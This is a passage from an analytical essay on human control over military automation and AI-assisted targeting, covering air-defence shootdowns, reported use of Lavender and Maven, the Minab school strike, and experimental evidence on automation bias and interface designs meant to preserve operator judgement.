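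A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same airliner without Aegis, and its captain judged the airliner to be no threat. The comparison suggests that stress and expectation mattered more than the technology, though the airliner was not heading for his ship. The crew of the Vincennes needed someone to check the altitude, which would have taken a few seconds. A general order to trust the machine less would not have helped them.

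### From practice to norm

No one at the Pentagon decided that Patriot crews should lose control, and the political scientist Ingvild Bode argues that states have similarly come to treat a very small human role as normal without ever debating it. She set out the general argument with Hendrik Huelss in 2018 and applied it to air defence with Tom Watts.

A norm here is a shared understanding of what is appropriate. States can create norms openly by negotiating treaties, and armed forces can create them through what they do. For example, a navy buys a gun with an automatic mode because missiles have become faster. Its crews learn to monitor the gun instead of aiming it, other navies buy similar guns, and each upgrade automates a little more. After some decades, it seems normal for an operator to have only a few seconds to use a veto, and diplomats who want to define meaningful human control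 have to start from that standard. An article in E-International Relations describes the argument as more about how practices that compromise human control become accepted than about the novelty of autonomy.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They place the human role near the bottom of Sharkey's five levels of human control. They found that when a system requires an operator's approval, the operator may in practice have only a limited time to veto its decision, because the operator has to keep up with the machine. As evidence that people accept this limited role, they cite the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons but did not consider air defence systems a problem. The campaign reasoned that these systems work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and let a human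 override them.

The Patriot history is good evidence that routine can shrink the human role, but weaker evidence that states find the result acceptable. The United States took firing authority away from Patriot crews after 2003, which it would be unlikely to have done if it had been satisfied with their control. Bode and Watts could answer that this changed who gave permission but left the operator's job much the same. Diplomatic silence is also hard to interpret, because governments may have accepted the practice or never thought about it.

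The study covers only air defence systems, so it cannot show whether the lower standard has spread to other weapons. Better evidence of a spread would be a government arguing that a weapon that attacks vehicles or people is acceptable because its operator has as much control as a Patriot crew.

### The case for automatic defence

Defenders of these systems can reply that the small human role suits the job. A close-in gun destroys an unmanned object seconds before it would kill people. Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that air defence systems have defended British forces from such attacks for decades. Hawley, despite his criticism, thinks that a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high degree of automation, because operators who controlled the system too closely could be overwhelmed. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that milder human control may be enough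 for certain defensive systems. An article in War on the Rocks argues that in ship self-defence, having a human in the loop can produce worse results than having none.

It is hard to say how many lives automatic defence has saved, because the Scud figures are disputed. But the deaths on the Stark show that people can also die when a crew holds fire.

This reply is convincing for a gun on the open sea whose crew has 21 seconds, but much less so for Patriot and Aegis, which also engage aircraft with people in them. Restricting a system to missiles works only if it identifies them correctly. In 2003 Patriot misidentified a Tornado as a missile, and it later shot down an F/A-18 after falsely detecting a ballistic missile. A rule that allowed automatic mode only against ballistic missiles would therefore not have saved the F/A-18.

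The argument from speed does not fit the Tornado case either. The Patriot crew had a minute, and waiting might have been enough to prevent the shootdown. The Army had trained them for the fastest threats, and they treated a slower one in the same way. The most persuasive form of Bode's argument is that armed forces accept a low standard of control for the hardest case, and routine then extends it to cases in which a person could do more. To prevent this, a force could require a separate justification for using automatic mode against each type of target and in each area, and switch back to semi-automatic when the justification no longer applies.

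Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise the system's decisions. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out a close-in gun in automatic mode, because nobody can scrutinise a decision in six seconds. Someone who wants to keep such guns must either accept less control over them or count the commander's earlier choice of mode, place and time as control. Bode and Watts think such choices matter but are not enough, because they consider control at the moment of use decisive.

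### The moral crumple zone

An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It found that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this finding hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the director's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it. Formal human approval makes this easier because it gives investigators a person to blame.

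Other accidents fit the pattern. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Bode and Watts, the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors. An Iranian general said that any mistake "was made by one of our members". When the destroyer USS John McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites that collision and the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that such accidents often begin with flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most testing until the design is nearly finished, when it is too late to change much.

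But operators do not always take the blame. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. In the Vincennes case, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings faulted the sailors and not Aegis. Yet none of the sailors faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The defense secretary ordered the withdrawal of a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff held Iran mainly responsible. The Pentagon also planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

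Whether blame is fair depends on what the operator could see, had time to check and could still change. The officer on the Vincennes could have read the correct altitude in front of him in a moment, so he bears some responsibility even if the displays were poor. The Tornado's attackers lacked the code and the communications that might have shown them their mistake. The tactical director is harder to judge. He could have ordered the missile destroyed in flight, but first he had to realise that his order had launched it and that the ballistic missile on the screen did not exist.

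## Approving targets that software recommends

A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because something may be about to hit it. An army choosing which buildings or people to bomb usually has more time, and it often uses decision-support systems, which cannot fire weapons.

When software recommends targets, a person formally decides on every strike. SIPRI (2025) compared such systems with autonomous weapons and found that both affect the human role in targeting decisions. Someone who can reject any target may still have little say over which targets she sees, what she knows about them and how long she has to review them.

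### From data to approval

Suppose an army wants to find the members of an armed group in a city. Its intelligence service collects phone records, photographs and messages. Engineers give a program examples of known members, and the program learns which patterns they share. It compares everyone else in the data with those patterns and gives each person a score from 1 to 100. A commander sets a threshold of 80, and everyone who scores higher goes on a list. An officer receives the names one at a time, each with a location, and approves or rejects a strike on each person.

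The officer makes only the last of these decisions. Other people chose the examples, and if they counted a police clerk as a known member, the program will look for more people like him. If the list runs short and the commander lowers the threshold to 70, more people become targets even though the approval procedure stays the same. The officer never sees the people who scored just below the threshold, so she can't compare her cases with theirs.

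The seven-step record would list "find" and "identify" as "machine" and "select" as "consent". It could still list "approve" as "person" if the software gives no advice on the strike itself. An inspector who looked only at the "approve" entry would conclude that a human was fully in charge.

Armies can also link several programs. The Conversation describes three that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, Lavender proposed people, and Where's Daddy? tracked those people and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. A mistake early in the chain can go uncorrected through every later step. If Lavender wrongly lists a man and Where's Daddy? correctly detects that he is home, the officer gets an accurate alert about someone who should not have been on the list.

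### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published on 3 April 2024. The journalist Yuval Abraham based it on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data to score most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and their homes as possible targets. The officers said the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

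The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had chosen someone. In a passage that Longreads (2024) republished, one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed wrongly.

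The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. The military said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and dismissed the magazine's figures as "baseless in fact". It has also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

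The two accounts conflict less over the software than over what officers did with it. A database that cross-references sources can still produce a list of suspects, and a directive that requires independent checks does not show that anyone made them. But the six people may not have seen how every unit worked, and their anonymity makes their account hard to test. Evidence published since has not settled the figures of 20 seconds and 10%. Later commentary often repeats them, but repetition adds no support. The Cove still treated them as disputed in 2026.

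### How long a check takes

The Cove argues that an army needs a clear procedure for approving targets that software recommends, whether officers spent 20 seconds on each or 200, and whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700. That is true, but the numbers limit what any procedure can achieve. The table assumes that an officer checks each of the 37,000 names once.

| Time per name | Total work | With 100 analysts working 10 hours a day |
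|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About two hours |
| 200 seconds | 2,056 hours | Two days |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | 12 days |

A single analyst working ten hours a day would finish the 20-second checks in three weeks, while 20-minute checks would take more than three years, so a long list creates pressure to check less. But a large army can find 100 analysts to share the work. If the officers' account is right, the army could have examined each person's file properly and chose to use the 20-second check instead.

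Even 20 minutes might cover only the person's identity. Before each strike, somebody also has to find out where he is and who is with him, which can't be done weeks in advance.

### Why a good classifier can produce a bad list

A program that rarely makes mistakes about any one person can still produce a list with many errors if the people it is looking for are rare. In a population of 100,000 in which 2% are true targets, a program that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would list 1,800 targets and 980 people who are not targets.

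- Of the 2,000 true targets, it flags 1,800.
- Of the 98,000 other people, it flags 980.

The list has 2,780 names, and 1,800 of them are right, which is about 65%. More than a third of the people on it are not targets. If *b* is the share of true targets in the population, *c* the share of them that the program catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

share of the list that is right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

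The result depends heavily on *b*. If 10% of the population were true targets, about 91% of the names the same program flagged would be correct. Lavender's reported list amounted to roughly 1.6% of Gaza's population of about 2.3 million, so the 2% case is closer. For 90% of the names to be correct in the 2% case, as the officers reported for Lavender, the program could wrongly flag only about one in 490 of the people who were not targets. Lavender may have been that accurate, but a buyer who hears that a program is "99% accurate" on ordinary people should not assume that 99% of the names on its list are correct.

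The calculation also shows that checking each person's sex achieves little. If all the true targets are men and half of the 980 wrongly flagged people are women, rejecting the women raises the share of correct names from 65% to 79%. But a program trained on data about male militants will probably flag mostly men. If women are only a tenth of those wrongly flagged, the check raises the share to just 67%. An analyst who rejected 90% of the wrong names and kept 95% of the right ones would raise it to about 95%, but she would need evidence about each person.

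### Maven in the war with Iran

The American counterpart, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) traces the system's use in targeting to at least 2019, when it supported the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

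American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. That is about one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received more attention than that because people can review targets in parallel. For example, 42 people each working an eight-hour shift could have spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. The pace is still a reason to ask who checked the targets and how, and the Pentagon has not given a full public answer.

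The military also used commercial language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to work in Maven. That work helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Contributed" could mean that Grok summarised reports or that it proposed targets. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over safeguards.

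The reliability of all this software is hard to judge. In early tests, human analysts correctly identified tanks 84% of the time. Maven did so 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Those tests show that weather can badly degrade image recognition, but they are weak evidence of the reliability of the version the military used in 2026. Language models fail differently, for example by inventing a fact and a source for it. An analyst who can recognise a blurry tank may be unprepared to spot one false sentence in a fluent paragraph about a building.

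### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT. A UN mission reported 157 deaths.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used target coordinates for the strike that were based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a person familiar with American officials' preliminary findings cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error was the probable cause.

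Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI. Public information showed that the site had a school, and satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who did not compare recent photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

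Reporting in July made this harder to describe as a simple oversight. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence was out of date. The sources said that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to verify it again for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, the officials' mistake was the opposite of automation bias, because they overrode a correct warning from the software.

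Software can contribute to a mistaken strike even when people also made errors. Programs that speed up planning also increase the number of warnings per hour, and a platform gives weak protection if its users can dismiss a warning without checking the site. Software and human judgement can also combine to cause an error. A program can process an old record correctly and recommend a school as a target, and the person who approves it may see nothing to show that the record is old.

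Investigators delivered their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the command then needed to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By early July the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, but the inquiry remained unpublished and the role of AI unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, the software could have played almost any role before that decision.

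Without the inquiry, there is no official answer to several questions:

- whether Maven or a language model proposed the school, raised its priority or only displayed it
- who bypassed the alerts, and whether those people knew which sites the alerts concerned
- whether anyone asked for a recent photograph of the site
- how long the people who approved the strike spent on it.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the defense secretary what part AI had played in selecting targets, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed requiring the Pentagon to report, within 60 days of the law's enactment, on its use of AI in the Iran strikes.

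Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning concerned targeting in general and could not settle what happened at Minab. The witnesses listed for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing on the same subject, came from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon, which holds the records.

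The duty to take precautions is the same whether a program or a person put the target on the list, so the legal question depends less on the software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reported that a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" in September to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission cited the attack on the school.

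### The case for the software

Minab also supports the case for using more software, because no analyst can read every report on 1,000 sites in a day, but a program can search them all for the word "school". Supporters say AI improves commanders' picture of the situation, reduces the mental burden on staff and speeds up their response, according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. People also make mistakes without software. The analysts in the early Maven tests missed or misidentified tanks about 16% of the time.

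Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Checking targets is a safer job for software than proposing them, because mistaking a barracks for a school wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while mistaking a school for a barracks may kill children. But analysts who come to rely on these checks will overlook problems that the software doesn't flag. The alerts at Minab suggest that a flag helps only if someone has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead.

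Human Rights Watch (2026) wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Under a narrow reading, the moratorium would still allow a program that only looks for reasons not to attack.

Supporters also point out that software can record the data behind a recommendation, the score, and how long the officer had the file open. Such records can correct faulty memories, as the Vincennes tapes did, but somebody has to decide to keep them. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Senators have proposed audit logs and records of targeting decisions, but Just Security found little guidance in their bills on what the military must keep so that investigators can reconstruct a decision.

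There is little evidence that targeting software has protected civilians in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced the technology, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The increase does not prove that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may have changed at the same time. The US military has also weakened the staff who could use better information to prevent civilian deaths. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians still exists because the law requires it, but has much less capacity.

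### Signs of rubber-stamping

A fixed quota is one of the easiest signs to find because someone has to communicate it. If a unit must deliver fifty targets a day, it has a reason to lower its threshold whenever good candidates run out. One of Abraham's sources said that superiors constantly pressed for more targets, and that officers lowered the threshold for attack on days when they had too few.

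Suppose the unit in the earlier example meets its quota by lowering the threshold, so that the program catches 95% of true targets instead of 90% but wrongly flags 3% of other people instead of 1%. The list grows from 2,780 names to 4,840. Only 100 of the 2,060 added names are true targets, and the other 1,960 are people the unit should not attack. The share of true targets on the whole list falls from 65% to 39%.

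Near-total approval is a more ambiguous sign, since an attentive officer with excellent software would also approve almost everything. It becomes suspicious when officers reject fewer names than are known to be wrong. If a sample shows that 10% of the names are wrong and officers reject only 1%, they are approving at least nine-tenths of the mistakes. It is also suspicious if officers approve the same share of targets after someone lowers the threshold for listing a target, because they should then find more to reject.

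The most serious sign is the lack of an independent source. An officer who checks a name against the same phone data that produced the score will usually agree with the program, however long she takes. The Cove proposes that a legal officer ask before each strike whether the target is lawful on evidence that the force holds "independent of the AI". An inspector can check this afterwards by drawing fifty approved targets at random and requesting, for each, one piece of evidence that an officer looked at before the strike and the program did not use, such as a recent photograph or an observer's report. If the file has none, the officer had no way to discover whether the program's data were wrong.

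## Keeping human judgement in use

A commander who finds that her officers approve targets without independent evidence can limit what the weapon may attack, change what the officers see on the screen, or reorganise their shifts. Few experiments show which of these changes reduce over-reliance on targeting software. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine and low-stakes online tasks.

### Before a force fields the weapon

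Limits on target type, area and duration leave an operator fewer mistakes to catch, though they do not make her more attentive. Suppose a program mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a rocket launcher. In a district with 1,000 lorries, it will wrongly flag about five per search. On a stretch of front with only 40, it will wrongly flag about one lorry in every five searches. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, and the limits add no delay to an attack. The drawback is that the weapon has to leave some enemy equipment alone. Limits fail if civilians move into the area after activation, or if commanders widen them whenever targets run short.

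A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Commanders can set limits days ahead with lawyers and maps, while an operator may have only seconds to decide. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) adds that designers must not give a person an impossible moral task, because that would put her in a "moral crumple zone", where she is blamed for outcomes she had little control over. An operator who has 2.5 seconds to judge each of four munitions faces such a task.

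Testing a weapon with its real crew can show whether they are able to do their task. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve American military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios using rifles fitted with an aid for telling friend from enemy. The aid was correct either 100% or 60% of the time, and the soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their view to varying degrees. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles significantly affected the results. A test with twelve people can reveal a large problem but is too small to measure a rare one.

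A test also has to last long enough for the crew to start trusting the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a breast X-ray experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the software first gained credibility with ten correct suggestions. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. On those, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. If a test begins with an obvious error, the crew might trust the software much less and pass too easily. A realistic test may take a day or more of a crew's time, and its result no longer holds once engineers update the software.

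### What the operator sees, and in what order

Requiring approval is safer than allowing a veto if the operator is distracted. In a simulation where one person controlled four armed drones, the veto arrangement gave the best results on several measures, but the drones destroyed friendly targets more often.

A veto is also hard to use well. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied air traffic controllers under a proposed system that would have them step in only when something went wrong. Controllers found early intervention hard to justify, and late intervention meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. An alarm didn't solve this, because designers typically set it to go off too early or too late. An operator watching a munition dive can likewise abort on a vague doubt and waste it, or wait until she can no longer stop it.

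People who must approve an automated system's actions can still miss problems with them. In a flight simulator, 30 pilots had to approve actions that the aircraft's automation proposed. They often failed to notice when an action conflicted with their goals or with air traffic control's instructions, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss the conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

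The effort needed to reject a recommendation also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work. A screen that lets operators approve with one click but requires a written reason to reject therefore pushes them towards approving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for both. This adds a little time for every target, and fails once operators start pasting in the same sentence.

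Software that explains itself may not help operators spot bad reasoning, although designers often hope it will. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't examine its content. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

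*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the answer took little effort compared with doing the task alone. An arrow pointing to what the software takes for a gun barrel lets the operator look and check, whereas "score 94, based on phone contacts" gives the operator nothing to look at.

Warnings and confidence scores have a poor record. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only an explanation. The Cove proposes that an operator read out the software's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising a strike. This would take only seconds, but nobody has tested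 it, and it could become a recital like the Patriot crews' drills. A confidence score also can't reveal errors in the data, such as the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

The screen can replace the score with evidence that the recommended target may be wrong, such as a conflicting sensor reading or a recent photograph of a playground. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this approach with others that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. The approach is promising because it gives operators a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, but there is little direct evidence that it works for weapons. It fails if the contrary evidence comes from the same faulty data as the recommendation, or if the screen shows so many trivial conflicts that operators stop reading them.

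### Judging before seeing the advice

The best experimental evidence for any of these interface changes comes from an online study in which Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. Researchers call such designs "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt quick judgements and make people think. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

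| | No AI | Advice at once | Answer first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when people saw it immediately. Forcing them to think recovered 19 of those points and did not lower their overall score. The three methods of forcing thought did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. When the researchers counted the whole answer, including the replacement, the fall in over-reliance could have been due to chance.

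People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an army that let operators choose their own interface might end up with a less safe one. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from these designs than others did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse.

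To answer first, a drone crew would watch the video without the software's box and label, and record what they think the vehicle is before seeing the software's answer. If this adds 30 seconds to each of 80 proposals in a shift, it adds 40 minutes in total. Operators can defeat the method by entering a careless first answer and, like the West Point cadets, they may then stick to their first answer against good advice. The method also requires a target that a person can judge unaided. An officer can form her own view of a vehicle on video, but she can hardly do so for a man whom software has picked out from millions of phone records.

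### During operations

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists many measures that an organisation can take once people are working with a system. It is a position paper on AI agents and reports no trials, so the list is more useful as a source of options than as evidence that they work.

One measure is to plant known errors and see whether the operator catches them. Airport scanners do this by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors may also reduce over-reliance directly. Lyell and Coiera's review found that people check more when a system's accuracy varies. Two planted errors per shift would make up 2.5% of an operator's 80 decisions.

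An operator who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still miss up to about 14% in the long run, and at two per shift, that test takes ten shifts. Planting false targets in a live weapon system is also dangerous. The software must make it impossible to fire at one, and an operator who suspects a drill may approve a real target because she thinks nothing will happen. Planting them in exercises is safer, though operators may be more alert there.

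Capping the number of decisions an operator makes per shift protects the time for each check. If a proper check takes six minutes, 80 proposals take eight hours without a break, so a cap of 40 per operator would require a second operator. The evidence for caps is indirect and comes mostly from experiments in which people became complacent while handling several tasks at once. A cap can't remove automation bias, which the students Skitka tested showed in little more than an hour. Commanders are also most likely to suspend this measure in a major battle, when operators need it most.

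Manual practice is meant to preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly work without AI and alternate between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. An hour of practice a week would take 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The radiology results suggest that skill helps but is not enough. Practice does little good if instructors use only clear pictures of familiar vehicles.

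Logs can show that operators are exercising less judgement before anyone makes a serious mistake. Mitchell and colleagues would watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for operators who stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of approvals, because a log of overrides leaves out targets that an operator approved but should have rejected. It also cites judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool but later returned to their old habits, so a log from the first few months can mislead. Logging takes operators almost no time, but it is a form of surveillance, and operators who know that managers track review times can leave a file open without reading it.

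Near-miss reports can reveal errors that the log records as normal. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, with some protection from penalties. Nobody appears to have tested whether such reporting reduces over-reliance on targeting software. Each report takes a few minutes. Reporting fails if crews expect punishment, if they never learn that a target was wrong, or if nobody acts on the reports, as happened with Patriot before 2003.

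The Cove also proposes a second authoriser for the riskiest strikes. Two-person crews did no better than individuals in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, so a second authoriser may only add delay. The second person is more likely to help if they see neither the software's advice nor the first person's answer.

### Delay and jamming

All this checking takes time, and soldiers under fire may die while an operator writes down her first judgement. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the operator approved 882 real targets and 85 wrong ones. If a forced pause cut her wrong approvals by a quarter, as in the food experiment, it would prevent about 21 wrong strikes. Escaped targets would outnumber prevented wrong strikes if more than about 21 of the 882 real targets got away during the extra 30 seconds.

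How much those two losses differ depends on the target. A rocket launcher may drive off within 30 seconds and fire again that night, while a headquarters building will still be there tomorrow. The objection is therefore strong for incoming missiles and some moving targets, but weak for a list of buildings. When a crew has only seconds, most of the human judgement has to go into the limits that commanders set beforehand.

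Jamming is a harder problem because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive human approval. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), which is not specifically about weapons, accepts that operation without a human may be appropriate where regular communication is impossible. But a lost link doesn't have to lead to an attack. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses contact, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

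An armed drone that loses its link could likewise abort or, like the Molniya, continue only against an object that a person had already chosen. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* would allow the second option, because the machine then carries out a moral decision that a person has made. Both options have military drawbacks. If a drone always aborts without a link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and in Ukraine jamming could then stop most attacks. A force that instead lets its drones keep searching for targets should at least restrict them to a small area and to targets that are military by nature, since nobody will be able to correct them.

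### The argument from human error

A more fundamental objection is that human judgement may not deserve so much protection. People get tired, frightened and angry, and the crew of the Vincennes misread an aircraft that their computer was tracking correctly. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) point out in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that even drone operators far from the battlefield suffer fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes.

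The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. He argued that a robot has no fear or desire for revenge, and that it can hold fire until it is sure of a target because it does not need to protect itself. It could also combine more information than a soldier can, avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected on the Vincennes, and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke rules derived from the law of war. He thought robots might one day obey the law better than people do, though not perfectly, and he supported a moratorium until they did.

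In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law if they are designed responsibly and used by experienced operators. Heller (2023) objects that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally. He is right, but the weapons should not be idealised either, because real ones make identification errors. An ethical governor that received Patriot's classification of the Tornado as an incoming missile would have had no reason to block the shot.

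One of the main advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons also doesn't require autonomy. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can wait until she is certain before firing, even at the risk of losing the drone, because she is not in danger herself. She may still be exhausted, but her commander can shorten her shift.

Removing anger does not remove the danger of atrocity either. *Crimes of Dispassion* points to colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, in which people used violence systematically. A soldier can refuse a criminal order, but an autonomous weapon will carry it out unless its programmers anticipated such an order and its commander has left their safeguards in place.

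*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers Heller by arguing that replacing people in a role thought to rest on human judgement carries moral weight, even if the machine does not "decide" as a person would. This argument does not depend on how accurate machines become, so it will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of unlawful deaths. Better tests of the machines could settle Arkin's factual claim, but even favourable results would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should answer for each killing.

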